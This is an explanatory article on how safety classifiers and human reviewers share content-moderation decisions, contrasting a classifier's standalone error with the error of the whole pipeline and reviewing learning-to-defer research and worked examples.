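# Classifier error and pipeline error when AI and people review content together

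## Classifiers, human reviewers and the two errors

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores an item (a social-media post, a prompt to a chatbot, the chatbot's output, an action by an AI agent) for how likely it is to break a rule or cause harm. Platforms and AI companies use classifiers because people cannot read everything. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's own figures for the spring of 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer per month. Often people decide some or all of the items, and the classifier selects which ones they review or informs their decisions. The pipeline is the whole system that produces the final decision on each item: the classifier, the routing rule that determines which items go to people, the review queue, and the reviewers.

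Suppose a ChatGPT user writes over several evenings about hurting people at a former workplace. The messages could be notes for a thriller or an actual plan. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles such a conversation. Automated systems, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, scan what users write and do for signs of a violation. Say a classifier flags anything that scores above a threshold of 0.8, and it gives this conversation 0.83 (both numbers are illustrative). Trained staff then review the flagged conversation along with the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, pass it on for a more detailed review, or find a violation serious enough for a ban, in which case OpenAI aims to cut off the user's access immediately. The user can appeal. If there is an imminent and credible risk to other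 people, OpenAI notifies the police.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for that number. Without one, an outsider cannot tell what share of flagged conversations ended with the police. The count also excludes conversations that never reached a reviewer. If the thriller notes had scored 0.75, nobody would have read them, and the classifier's output would have been the final decision. If the notes were in fact a plan, nobody would have corrected the classifier's mistake.

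### Scores, thresholds and outcomes

A threshold turns scores into two groups, flagged and not flagged, and each group contains harmful and harmless items. Take 10,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier that flags 160 of them:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 9,820 (true negatives) |

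Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 160, or 50%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 80 of 9,900, or about 0.8%. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

The base rate has a large effect on precision even when the classifier stays the same. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers annotated 540,000 tweets, a representative sample of one day on Twitter in September 2022. The paper estimates that 0.29% were hateful. At that base rate, a classifier with the recall and false-positive rate in the table would find 23 of the 29 harmful posts in 10,000 and raise about 81 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 50% to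 about 22%. Test sets usually contain a larger share of harmful material. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses two collections of comments, one with 2.5% toxic comments and the other with 9.6%.

Rarity also makes accuracy alone a poor measure of a classifier. The classifier in the table is wrong on 100 of 10,000 posts, an error rate of 1%, but a classifier that never flags anything would have the same error rate.

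Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision. How much precision is lost for a given gain in recall depends on the classifier and the material. The loss is large for hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages they studied. Much of the difficulty came from posts that were profane or aggressive but did not attack a protected group, which made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets.

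OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse in November 2026, and the performance figures below are all the company's own. Reviewers confirmed 72% of its flags on production images as new abuse material, a measure of precision, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that, compared with the older system, the classifier gave reviewers 48% fewer images, found about as many abusive images, and flagged images that were about twice as likely to show abuse. These figures are consistent, since the same number of true positives among 52% as many flags gives 1.9 times the precision. Recall varied by racial group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward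 for Child Safety* that, on the main detection signal, the classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in OpenAI's evaluation.

Precision is much easier to measure in operation than recall, because reviewers already check the flagged items and their decisions supply the labels. Recall also requires labels for the items the classifier let through, and a pipeline that reviews only flagged items produces none. This problem is called selective labels, because true labels exist only for the items sent to review.

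Unlike the measures so far, AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on where the threshold sits. It is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. Suppose two harmful posts score 0.9 and 0.4, and five harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful post scores higher in nine of the ten possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.9. A classifier that scored posts at random would get 0.5 on average.

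A classifier can rank content well and still offer no good threshold. In the sample that Tonneau and colleagues collected, about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, which is a strong ranking. But only 0.29% of all tweets in the sample were hateful, so roughly one tweet in 22 in that top slice was hateful. Removing the whole slice automatically would be indefensible, though human reviewers would find far more hateful tweets in it than in a random sample of the same size.

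A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual probabilities of harm, so that about 80% of items scored 0.8 are harmful, and likewise at every other score. The classifier in the table is not calibrated if its threshold is 0.8. All 160 flagged posts would then have scored above 0.8, so at least 128 should be harmful, but only 80 are. Calibration and AUC are separate properties. Squaring every score of a calibrated classifier (0.9 becomes 0.81, 0.4 becomes 0.16) would ruin its calibration but leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged.

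In all of these measures, "harmful" means harmful according to a reference label, the label that an evaluator treats as correct. People assign these labels, and they disagree. In the Twitter study, three annotators judged each tweet, and they agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful and which were merely offensive. Kivlichan and colleagues make the same point about toxicity labels, which can change with how the rater reads the comment or the guidelines. Some of what counts as classifier error is therefore disagreement between people.

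### Four ways to divide the work

The table's cells describe the classifier's outputs. The items that people see determine which of the classifier's mistakes reach the final decision. At least four arrangements are common.

People may review only the flagged items, while everything else passes. The ChatGPT conversation was handled this way. Reddit works in much the same way. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes how user reports and a rule-based tool named AutoModerator send items to a moderation queue, where the community's moderators decide whether each one stays. OpenAI requires a similar arrangement from outside users of its image classifier. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an announcement by a maker of free moderation tools, an organisation gets access only if it can have flagged images reviewed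 and can send reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. Reviewers in these systems can undo false positives but not false negatives, which they never see. A common variant has no fixed threshold. Reviewers start with the highest-scoring item and work down until their time runs out, so the cutoff depends on review capacity, the number or share of items people can review in a given period.

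Another arrangement uses two thresholds. The classifier removes posts that score above the upper one, say 0.95, keeps those that score below the lower one, say 0.3, and leaves the rest to people. Lykouris and Weng describe this as the design of existing moderation systems. They explain that human review is most useful for borderline posts because those are the most likely to turn out differently from their estimates. Reviewers don't see the classifier's confident mistakes, such as removing a news report that quotes a slur and scores 0.97, so those mistakes stand.

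In some fields, people decide every case after seeing the classifier's output. Lykouris and Weng call this augmentation and give healthcare, bail decisions and the screening of calls to child-maltreatment hotlines as examples. In such a system, the classifier's errors affect outcomes only by influencing the person who makes the decision.

Automatic action can also come first, with people checking a sample of cases or appeals afterwards. When ChatGPT detects a request for child sexual abuse material, it stops the conversation, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* reports that the user can then appeal through a link in an email, and that the account is permanently closed only after a separate review. Appeals reveal false positives but not false negatives, because a user whose violation went unnoticed has no reason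 to complain. Reviewing a random sample that includes items the classifier passed can reveal both.

Real services mix these arrangements. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examines how long labels take to appear on the social network Bluesky. Some appear within seconds and at scale, which suggests automation. Others, such as the labels for threats and takedowns, take hours or days and seem to involve more human oversight. This inference rests on timing alone, but it agrees with Bluesky's account of combining people and AI. A single error figure for Bluesky's moderation would therefore average over quite different processes.

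### Standalone error and pipeline error

There are accordingly two quantities that someone might mean by "the error". Write x for an item, y for its correct label and h(x) for the classifier's decision about it. The standalone error is

E[loss(h(x), y)]

Here loss(h(x), y) is the penalty for deciding h(x) when the truth is y, and E is the average over all incoming items. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the standalone error is the share of items the classifier gets wrong, which is 0.01 for the one in the table. An operator who considers a missed threat worse than a wrongful ban can set a larger penalty for missed threats. Either way, the calculation treats every output of the classifier as if it were the final decision.

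The pipeline error follows each item to the decision that actually took effect:

E[(1 − r(x)) loss(h(x), y) + r(x)(loss(d(x), y) + c)]

The routing rule r(x) equals 1 if a person reviews the item and 0 if not. For an unreviewed item, the second half of the expression is zero, so only the classifier's loss counts. For a reviewed item, the first half is zero, which leaves the loss of the reviewer's decision, d(x), plus c, the penalty for one review. The penalty has to be in the same unit as the loss, so setting c at 0.05 means that twenty reviews are as bad as one wrong decision.

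Suppose reviewers check the 160 flagged posts in the table and decide 16 of them wrongly. They never see the classifier's 20 false negatives, so the final decisions contain 36 errors in 10,000 posts, or 0.0036. With c = 0.05, the 160 reviews count as 8 more errors, which brings the formula's total to 0.0044. Reporting the 36 wrong decisions and the 160 reviews separately avoids having to agree on a value for c. Kivlichan and colleagues also proposed a measure called review efficiency, the share of reviewed items on which the classifier alone would have been wrong. In this example it is 80 of 160, or 50%.

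The formula comes from research on learning to defer, the study of classifiers that can hand a case to an expert. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) defined a system loss with one term for the classifier's decisions and another for the expert's. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) split the expert's term into the expert's error and an added penalty, which may differ from case to case. Current work keeps this form. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) includes the separate penalty c. It also shows that removing the term for the expert's loss leaves the reject option that Chow studied in 1970, in which a classifier may decline to answer for a fixed penalty and the model does not cover what happens to the declined cases. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) omits the separate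 penalty and counts only wrong decisions.

Much of the literature on moderation simplifies the reviewer's term further. Kivlichan and colleagues and Lykouris and Weng, for example, both assume that reviewers are always right, so that loss(d(x), y) is zero. This makes the mathematics tractable, but it is hard to reconcile with the moderate agreement among trained annotators. The notation d(x) also leaves out two things that can affect a reviewer's decision. First, a reviewer may have information that the classifier lacks, as OpenAI's staff do if they read a user's earlier conversations and the classifier scored only one, so a person can outperform even the best possible classifier on some items. Second, if the reviewer sees the classifier's output before deciding, d depends on h as well as on x. The same person might clear a post marked 0.3 but remove an identical post marked 0.9.

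Replacing one classifier with another can therefore change the pipeline error in three ways. It changes the decisions on items that nobody reviews. Where the routing rule uses the classifier's score, it also changes r, and so which items people review. It can also change d. The standalone error measures only the classifier's own decisions, and it counts them on every item, including those that a person will decide. The two errors can thus rank a pair of classifiers differently, and the question is when a lower standalone error fails to lower the pipeline error.

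## Why the most accurate classifier may not give the most accurate pipeline

A classifier with a lower standalone error can leave the pipeline with more errors for two reasons. First, the threshold that minimises the classifier's own errors may send too few or too many items to people. Second, a model that is too simple to be accurate on every item will be more accurate on some than on others, and the model with the lowest average error may do worse than another on the items that nobody reviews. An operator can change a threshold in minutes, but changing which items a model is accurate on usually means retraining it.

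### The threshold

In this example, a classifier screens 10,000 items, of which 100 are harmful, using one of two thresholds. At the higher threshold (setting A), it flags 60 harmful and 40 harmless items. At the lower threshold (setting B), it flags 90 harmful and 410 harmless items. Reviewers see only the flagged items. They confirm 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly remove 2% of the harmless ones.

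| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items not flagged | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless items flagged | 40 | 410 |
| **Standalone errors** | **80** | **420** |
| Harmful items not flagged | 40 | 10 |
| Harmful items that reviewers clear | 6 | 9 |
| Harmless items that reviewers remove | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| **Pipeline errors** | **46.8** | **27.2** |
| Reviews | 100 | 500 |

In setting B, the classifier alone makes more than five times as many errors, but the pipeline makes 42% fewer. The difference comes from the 400 items that only B flags, of which 30 are harmful and 370 are harmless. For the classifier alone, flagging these items replaces 30 misses with 370 false alarms. In the pipeline, nobody corrects the classifier's misses, but reviewers correct most of its false alarms. They remove 27 of the 30 harmful items and only about 7 of the 370 harmless ones.

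B's advantage depends on the penalty for each review. Its 400 extra reviews prevent 19.6 errors, or 0.049 errors each, so A is better again if the penalty is more than 0.049 errors per review. The penalty of 0.05 used earlier is just above that threshold and brings the total to 51.8 for A and 52.2 for B.

The same arithmetic gives a rule for a single item with probability p of being harmful. If nobody reviews it, it stays up, and the expected loss is p. If someone reviews it, the expected loss is 0.1p for clearing a harmful item, plus 0.02(1 − p) for removing a harmless one, plus the cost of the review, c. Review is better when

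p > (0.02 + c) / 0.92

If reviews are free, people should see any item with more than a 2.2% chance of being harmful. A classifier that acts alone should flag an item only if it has more than a 50% chance of being harmful. Of the 400 extra items in setting B, 7.5% are harmful, which is far below 50% but well above 2.2%. Some of the 400 are presumably much more likely to be harmful than others, so a threshold between A and B might work better than either.

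The standalone error counts a missed threat and a false alarm equally. Penalizing them differently narrows the disagreement between classifier and pipeline, but only an extreme difference removes it. Judged alone, the classifier does better in setting B only if a miss is more than 12.3 times as bad as a wrongful removal, whereas the pipeline with free reviews does better in setting B whenever a miss is more than 0.27 times as bad. An operator who considers a miss five times as bad would therefore choose the wrong setting by looking at the classifier alone. AUC would not help the operator choose, because it is the same for both settings.

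The example also assumes that reviewers work as well with 500 items as with 100. If the longer queue made them less careful, B would lose its lead once they confirmed fewer than about 68% of the harmful items, or wrongly removed more than about 6.8% of the harmless ones.

Sorkin and Woods (1985) made this point long before machine-learned moderation. Their paper, *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied settings such as aircraft cockpits and power plant control rooms, where an automated monitor raises an alarm and a person checks the data and confirms or rejects it. They modelled the person and the machine as two imperfect detectors with partly overlapping information. Designers usually chose the alarm threshold that gave the machine the best detection and false-alarm rates by itself. Sorkin and Woods concluded that this choice "will not yield optimal performance for the overall human-machine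 system", and that designers could gain a lot by taking the operator's workload into account when setting the alarm. This result came from a mathematical model and did not imply that a lower threshold is always better.

Sorkin and Woods's analysis can favour a higher alarm threshold. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, cite Sorkin and Woods for the finding that a person and machine together may do better than the person alone only if false alarms are relatively rare. People who hear many false alarms may start to ignore the alarms, unlike the reviewers in the example above.

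Pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments nevertheless did better with an alert that gave more false alarms and fewer misses. Student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while they watched a traffic display for possible collisions. An alert helped them, but in both experiments its basic version was wrong about 20 of every 80 aircraft, a standalone error of 25%. It made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in the first experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second. The pilots judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better with the second setting, even though they complied less with the alerts. This comparison is between two separate experiments, and 46 of the 80 aircraft were on a collision course, so it is weak evidence about the right balance when one item in a hundred is harmful. It does show that two alarms with the same error rate can lead to different results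 once people use them.

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) look for the pair of thresholds that gives the best final decisions for a fixed number of reviews. If the scores are calibrated and reviewers never err, reviewing an item with score p prevents an expected min(p, 1 − p) errors, because the better automatic decision would be wrong with that probability. Reviewing the items with scores closest to 0.5 therefore maximises accuracy.

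That answer depends on the measure. For F1, which combines precision and recall, the best single cutoff is half the F1 score achieved, so a classifier with an F1 of 0.6 should have a cutoff of 0.3, and the most useful reviews are no longer centred on 0.5. The paper's main formula is also flawed because it counts only true positives, which an operator could maximise by removing everything without review. A footnote suggests counting all correct decisions instead, and the result about 0.5 depends on that version. The tests are simulations with artificial scores and reviewers who make no mistakes.

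### Where a limited model is accurate

A second example has no flagging threshold. Suppose a model has to rate the severity of each item from 0 to 10. Half of the items have a true severity of 0 and the other half 10, but the model can only predict one number for all of them. The penalty is the squared distance between the prediction and the true severity.

A model working alone should predict 5, which is off by 5 on every item and gives an average loss of 25. Predicting 0 would be right on half of the items and off by 10 on the rest, for an average loss of 50. But if a perfect reviewer takes all the items worth 10, a model that predicts 0 is right on every remaining item. The pipeline's loss is then 0, even though that model has twice the loss when it works alone. A model that predicts 5 is still off by 5 on the remaining half, so the pipeline's loss is 12.5.

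The reviewer takes the same items in both cases, so the difference in pipeline error comes entirely from the choice of model. Real classifiers are much less limited than this one, but a small model that has to scan every message may have a milder form of the same limitation. It might learn plain threats well, or learn both plain and coded threats moderately well. If reviewers will see the coded threats anyway, the model that learns plain threats well could be better for the pipeline, despite its higher standalone error.

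The slope of the loss explains why 5 stops being the best prediction. If the model predicts a, its loss is a² on the items worth 0 and (10 − a)² on the items worth 10. At a = 5, raising the prediction increases the first loss at a rate of 10 and reduces the second at the same rate. Each group makes up half of the items, so they contribute +5 and −5 to the slope of the average loss, and these cancel. Once the reviewer takes the items worth 10, the −5 drops out. The slope is then +5, so lowering the prediction reduces the pipeline's loss, and continues to do so until the prediction reaches 0.

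Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) generalised this argument in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, where "triage" means routing. In the notation used so far, they look for the routing rule r and the model h that minimise the pipeline error L(r, h) while people review at most a share b of the items. This cap replaces the penalty c. The reviewer's decision d is random because different reviewers may judge the same item differently. Okati and colleagues show that replacing individual answers with the reviewers' average would distort the result. If an item is worth 5, and half of the reviewers say 4 and the other half 6, the average is right, but each review has a squared loss of 1.

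Let h₀ be the model with the lowest standalone loss. Proposition 2 says that people can improve on it whenever there is some group of items V on which they do better:

∫_V E[loss(h₀(x), y) | x] dP > ∫_V E[loss(d, y) | x] dP

The integrals add up the expected losses over V, weighting each item by how often it occurs. If the inequality holds, some routing rule r gives L(r, h₀) < L(0, h₀), where 0 is the rule that sends nothing to people. The proof uses the rule that sends V to people and leaves the rest to the model. Human review may therefore reduce the loss even if the model is more accurate than people on average. For a fixed model, the best routing rule sends people the items on which the model's expected loss exceeds theirs by the most, stopping at the cap or earlier if people no longer have an advantage.

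Proposition 2 keeps the model fixed. Proposition 4 concerns whether h₀ is still the right model once people take some of the items. Write θ for the model's adjustable parameters and θ₀ for their values in h₀. Let r₀ be the best routing rule for h₀, and let V now be the items that r₀ sends to people. If

∫_V E[∇_θ loss(h_θ(x), y) | x] dP ≠ 0 at θ = θ₀

then L(r₀, h₀) > min_θ L(r_θ, h_θ), where r_θ is the best routing rule for the model with parameters θ. The symbol ∇_θ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. In words, if the average gradient on the reviewed items is not zero, some other model with its own routing rule gives a lower pipeline loss.

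The proof generalises the example. Because h₀ has the lowest standalone loss, its gradient over all items is zero. If the gradient on the reviewed items is not zero, the gradient on the unreviewed items must cancel it. The pipeline loss excludes the model's loss on reviewed items, so only the gradient on the unreviewed items remains. A small enough step against that gradient reduces the pipeline loss, even if the routing rule stays the same. Choosing a new routing rule for the changed model can only reduce it further. The proof applies to the example because the gradient on the reviewed items there is −5.

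The proposition does not establish how large the improvement will be. It also requires a loss with a gradient, such as squared loss or cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. A count of wrong decisions has no useful gradient, because it jumps when a score crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else. So a retrained model could have a lower pipeline loss in training and still make the same number of wrong decisions.

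### Training on the items left to the model

The training method that Okati and colleagues propose follows from the proof. It begins with no items going to people. For each small batch of training items, it subtracts the human loss from the model's loss on each item and sorts the items by the difference. It sets aside the items on which people have the largest advantage, up to the share b, but never one on which the model does better. It then adjusts the model using only the remaining items. The process repeats, and the group set aside changes as the model changes.

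Under mild conditions, each round lowers the pipeline loss, but the method may settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall. For convex losses, where any local minimum under a fixed routing rule is also the best solution for that rule, the paper proves a limit on how far the result can be from the best one. That limit does not shrink to zero with more training, and it grows as b approaches 1. Nobody knows the correct label or the reviewer's answer for a new item in advance, so a second model has to learn which items to send to people.

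The paper's first experiment is a richer version of the constant-prediction example. It uses 72 points whose true values follow one S-shaped curve in some regions and a steeper one in others. The model can only fit a single curve of this kind. Simulated experts give the true value plus some noise, and the amount of noise varies by region. There is no limit on reviews. The average squared losses were:

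| Model | Routing rule | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for all items | No reviews | 0.0053 |
| Trained for all items | Best for this model | 0.0020 |
| Trained with routing | Best for the model trained for all items | 0.0031 |
| Trained with routing | Best for this model | 0.0009 |

Adding people cut the loss by 62%, and training the model for its part of the work cut the remaining loss by 55%. The retrained model had very high losses in the regions where experts took over, so it would have looked poor in a standalone test. The third row shows the risk of replacing one component at a time. With the old routing rule, the new model did worse than the model it replaced, because some of the items it could not handle no longer went to people.

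Okati and colleagues then used two real datasets. One contains 24,783 tweets with terms from a hate-speech lexicon. Three to five crowdworkers had labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The other contains 10,000 galaxy images, each with at least 30 labels, from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape. The researchers used a text neural network for the tweets and a 50-layer neural network for the images. They compared their method with four others, including one by Bansal and colleagues that accounts for the reviewers' average accuracy during training. The most relevant comparison here is with a model trained on all items and then combined with its own learned routing rule, because it differs from the proposed method mainly in how the model was trained.

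On both datasets, the new method achieved the lowest test error across all methods and caps, with a cap of 80% for the tweets and 60% for the galaxies. These caps allow far more review than people could do on a large platform. The paper plots the errors but doesn't give the numbers in the text. With a high enough cap, the routing rule sent almost all tweets to people, which the paper takes as a sign that people were more accurate than the model throughout. But the correct label was the most common answer among the annotators, and the simulated reviewer's answer came from those same annotators. Each tweet had only three to five annotators, so a reviewer's own vote often helped decide what counted as correct. This makes people look more accurate than independent reviewers would. The experiment supports the claim that training for the pipeline can help, but it gives little indication of how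 much it would help a platform that reviews a tiny share of its posts.

Later work found that a method may fail to find a better combination of classifier and routing rule even when one exists. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, generated data with 30 features on which a linear classifier and a linear routing rule could together make no errors. People were always right in one region, and a straight boundary separated the two classes in the other. An exact search and a new training loss came close to zero error, but none of the earlier methods they tested did, including the one by Okati and colleagues. In a noisier version with 1,000 training items, where the lowest possible error was 7.5%, the exact search reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8%, and the best earlier method 21.4%.

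They also proved that, even if a perfect linear pair exists, no fast algorithm can be guaranteed to find a linear pair with an error noticeably below 50%, unless two classes of computational problems that most researchers believe to be different (NP and RP) are the same. When no people are involved, finding a perfect linear classifier for the same kind of data is easy by comparison, if one exists. This is a good practical reason to keep training classifiers for standalone accuracy, even though it may not be the right target.

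### When the gap closes

These results show that a more accurate classifier does not always make the pipeline more accurate. They do not show that it usually makes the pipeline worse, and under some conditions lower classifier error does mean lower pipeline error.

The disagreement in the threshold example disappears if the operator sets the threshold and the routing rule for the whole pipeline. The choice between A and B then depends on the final errors and the cost of review, not on the classifier's standalone error. This also makes comparisons between different classifiers fairer. Suppose people review everything that is flagged, and one classifier has higher recall than another at every false-positive rate. If both thresholds are set for the pipeline, that classifier will also give the lower pipeline error, provided that reviews are cheap compared with errors and that reviewers do equally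 well whichever classifier flags the items. But if one classifier is better at high thresholds and the other at low ones, the one with the lower standalone error may still give the higher pipeline error.

Operators may not have the information needed to find the right threshold, such as the reviewers' error rates and the share of harmful items at each score. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (*Human Factors*, 2017), a study of how people adjust alarm settings, concluded that users often cannot identify the best setting, partly because the necessary information is difficult to collect.

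The training problem disappears if the model is flexible enough to match the true probability of harm for every item. Such a model does not have to be worse on one item to be better on another, so it is as good as it can be on whichever items people leave to it. In the example, a model that could predict two different numbers would predict 0 and 10, and no other model would be better, whoever the reviewer was. Calibration alone is not enough. If 1% of items are harmful, a classifier that gives every item a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not distinguish between any two items.

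How quickly the gap shrinks as models become more flexible is less clear. Research on the question compares two procedures, which the survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) calls staged and joint learning. In staged learning, developers first train the most accurate classifier they can and then fit a routing rule to it. In joint learning, they train both together. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* gives bounds on the worst-case difference in pipeline error between the best possible results of the two:

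1 / (d(H) + 1) ≤ worst-case gap ≤ d(R) / d(H)

Here d(H) and d(R) are the VC dimensions of the available classifiers and routing rules. The VC dimension of a set of models is the largest number of items they can label in every possible way, which is a measure of the set's flexibility. Linear classifiers with 30 features have a VC dimension of 31, so for some data and some reviewer the gap is at least 1/32, or about 3 percentage points. If the classifiers are 100 times as flexible as the routing rules, the upper bound is 1 percentage point. The upper bound holds for the best-designed set of classifiers of a given flexibility, so it does not guarantee a small gap for any particular set. The lower bound describes the worst case, and typical data may show no gap.

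The paper also tested the trend on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, using a simulated expert that was perfect on five categories and guessed on the others. The advantage of joint learning shrank as the classifier grew. Joint learning needs the expert's answer for each training item, while a classifier trained for standalone accuracy needs only the correct labels. When the expert had answered only a small part of the training data, the staged pipeline was more accurate.

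A zero gradient on the reviewed items is a third case, but a weaker one, because it only means that Proposition 4 no longer proves that a better model exists. In the example with items worth 0 and 10, if people review a random half, the reviewed items have the same mix of values as the full set, so the slopes cancel. The best prediction for that routing rule is still 5, with a pipeline loss of 12.5. But sending all the items worth 10 to people and predicting 0 would reduce the loss to 0. A model that predicts 5 is equally wrong on every item, so its losses don't show that one half would be better to review than the other.

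In experiments, joint training has reduced the loss by anywhere from nothing to most of it. *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) compared joint training with a fixed classifier trained beforehand. On Galaxy Zoo, for one way of combining the model with people, joint training reduced the loss by 21–73% when the model had one layer, but only by 10–15% when it had two. On CAMELYON16, a set of pathology images, joint training reduced the loss by up to 15% for a two-layer model with 20 hidden units. With 50 units, the two approaches performed equally well.

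Despite that shrinkage, the problem may not disappear as safety classifiers become larger, because model size was not the only factor. Some of the two-layer models that tied when all errors counted equally no longer tied when some errors counted more than others, which is the usual case for safety classifiers. With unequal errors, joint training reduced the loss by up to 10%.

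## Training a classifier for the pipeline it will serve

Developers normally train a classifier to match the correct labels, as if it were going to work alone. They can instead use a training objective that accounts for the people who will work with it. The right objective depends on how the pipeline determines when a person steps in. In some pipelines, people see a recommendation for every item and choose whether to rely on it. In others, a routing rule assigns each item to the classifier or to a person, and developers can train the rule together with the classifier.

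### When people can accept or ignore a recommendation

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a classifier that only gives advice. It recommends a label and states its confidence p. The user either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the task alone, which costs λ in time and effort. A right decision earns 1 and a mistake costs β:

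| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

The user solves any item correctly with probability a, and treats p as the true probability that the recommendation is right. Accepting then has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p)β, and solving has an expected payoff of a − (1 − a)β − λ. A rational user accepts if the first is at least as large as the second:

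(1 + β)p − β ≥ (1 + β)a − β − λ

Adding β to both sides and dividing by 1 + β gives the acceptance threshold c:

p ≥ c = a − λ/(1 + β)

In the main experiment, a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so c = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Even a user who never makes mistakes should accept advice that is wrong a quarter of the time, because solving the task themselves takes away half the value of a right decision. At exactly 0.75, accepting the advice and solving the task both have an expected value of 0.5.

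When the classifier's confidence is below the threshold, the user ignores its recommendation and gets 0.5. Raising the classifier's accuracy on those items from 50% to 70% therefore doesn't help the team. Suppose one calibrated classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on half of the items and 0.7 on the other half, and another has 0.9 on 70% of the items and 0.5 on the rest. The first is right 80% of the time and the second 78%. But accepting a recommendation at 0.9 yields 0.8 on average, so the team averages 0.65 per item with the first classifier and 0.71 with the second.

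Bansal and colleagues tested whether training could produce classifiers of the second kind. They used two synthetic datasets and four real ones, which covered German credit applications, FICO credit risk, reoffending, and deaths in hospital (MIMIC). On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network with log-loss (cross-entropy), then continued training with an objective based on the team's payoff. They could not start with the payoff objective because an untrained classifier is unsure about nearly everything, and the payoff is flat below the threshold, which leaves no gradient for training to use.

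The table shows how the payoff objective changed the results, averaged over 50 splits into training and test data. Each cell gives the linear model's result first, then the neural network's.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | −0.247 / −0.244 | +0.013 / +0.028 | −0.075 / −0.074 |
| German credit | −0.015 / −0.036 | 0 / −0.027 | −0.019 / −0.056 |
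| MIMIC | −0.004 / −0.001 | +0.066 / +0.049 | −0.035 / −0.029 |
| Reoffending | −0.170 / −0.168 | +0.015 / +0.033 | −0.020 / −0.021 |
| Moons (synthetic) | −0.020 / 0 | +0.079 / +0.049 | −0.006 / +0.006 |
| Scenario1 (synthetic) | −0.165 / −0.100 | +0.102 / +0.080 | +0.061 / +0.057 |

Expected utility rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and in nine of those ten the classifier became less accurate, which is the evidence for the paper's main claim. (For the linear model on Scenario1, the paper's text gives a rise of 0.082, from 0.524 to 0.606, but its table gives 0.102.) However, empirical utility fell in nine of the 12 comparisons, including all eight on real data.

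Empirical utility is the payoff from decisions based on whether they were right or wrong. Expected utility replaces the result of each accepted recommendation with the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Suppose the user accepts ten recommendations, each with a confidence of 0.8, and eight are right. If each right recommendation counts as 1 and each wrong one as −1, the empirical utility is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. For expected utility, each right recommendation counts as 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and each wrong one as 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, so the average is 0.36. If the classifier raises its confidence to 0.99 without changing any labels, expected utility rises to about 0.59, while empirical utility stays at 0.6.

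Expected utility can therefore improve just because a classifier becomes more confident. In this example the overconfident classifier scores better than the calibrated one, although Bansal and colleagues present expected utility as a measure that encourages calibration. Their plots for Scenario1 and MIMIC do show the retrained classifiers making more high-confidence predictions.

The FICO and reoffending results have another explanation. In all four comparisons, expected and empirical utility were both 0.500 after retraining, the same as when the user works alone. On FICO, the retrained classifier was always unsure, so the user solved every case. The paper counts this as an improvement because the original linear classifier had an expected utility of 0.487. But that classifier's empirical utility was 0.575, so retraining removed advice that had helped the user do better than they would have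 alone.

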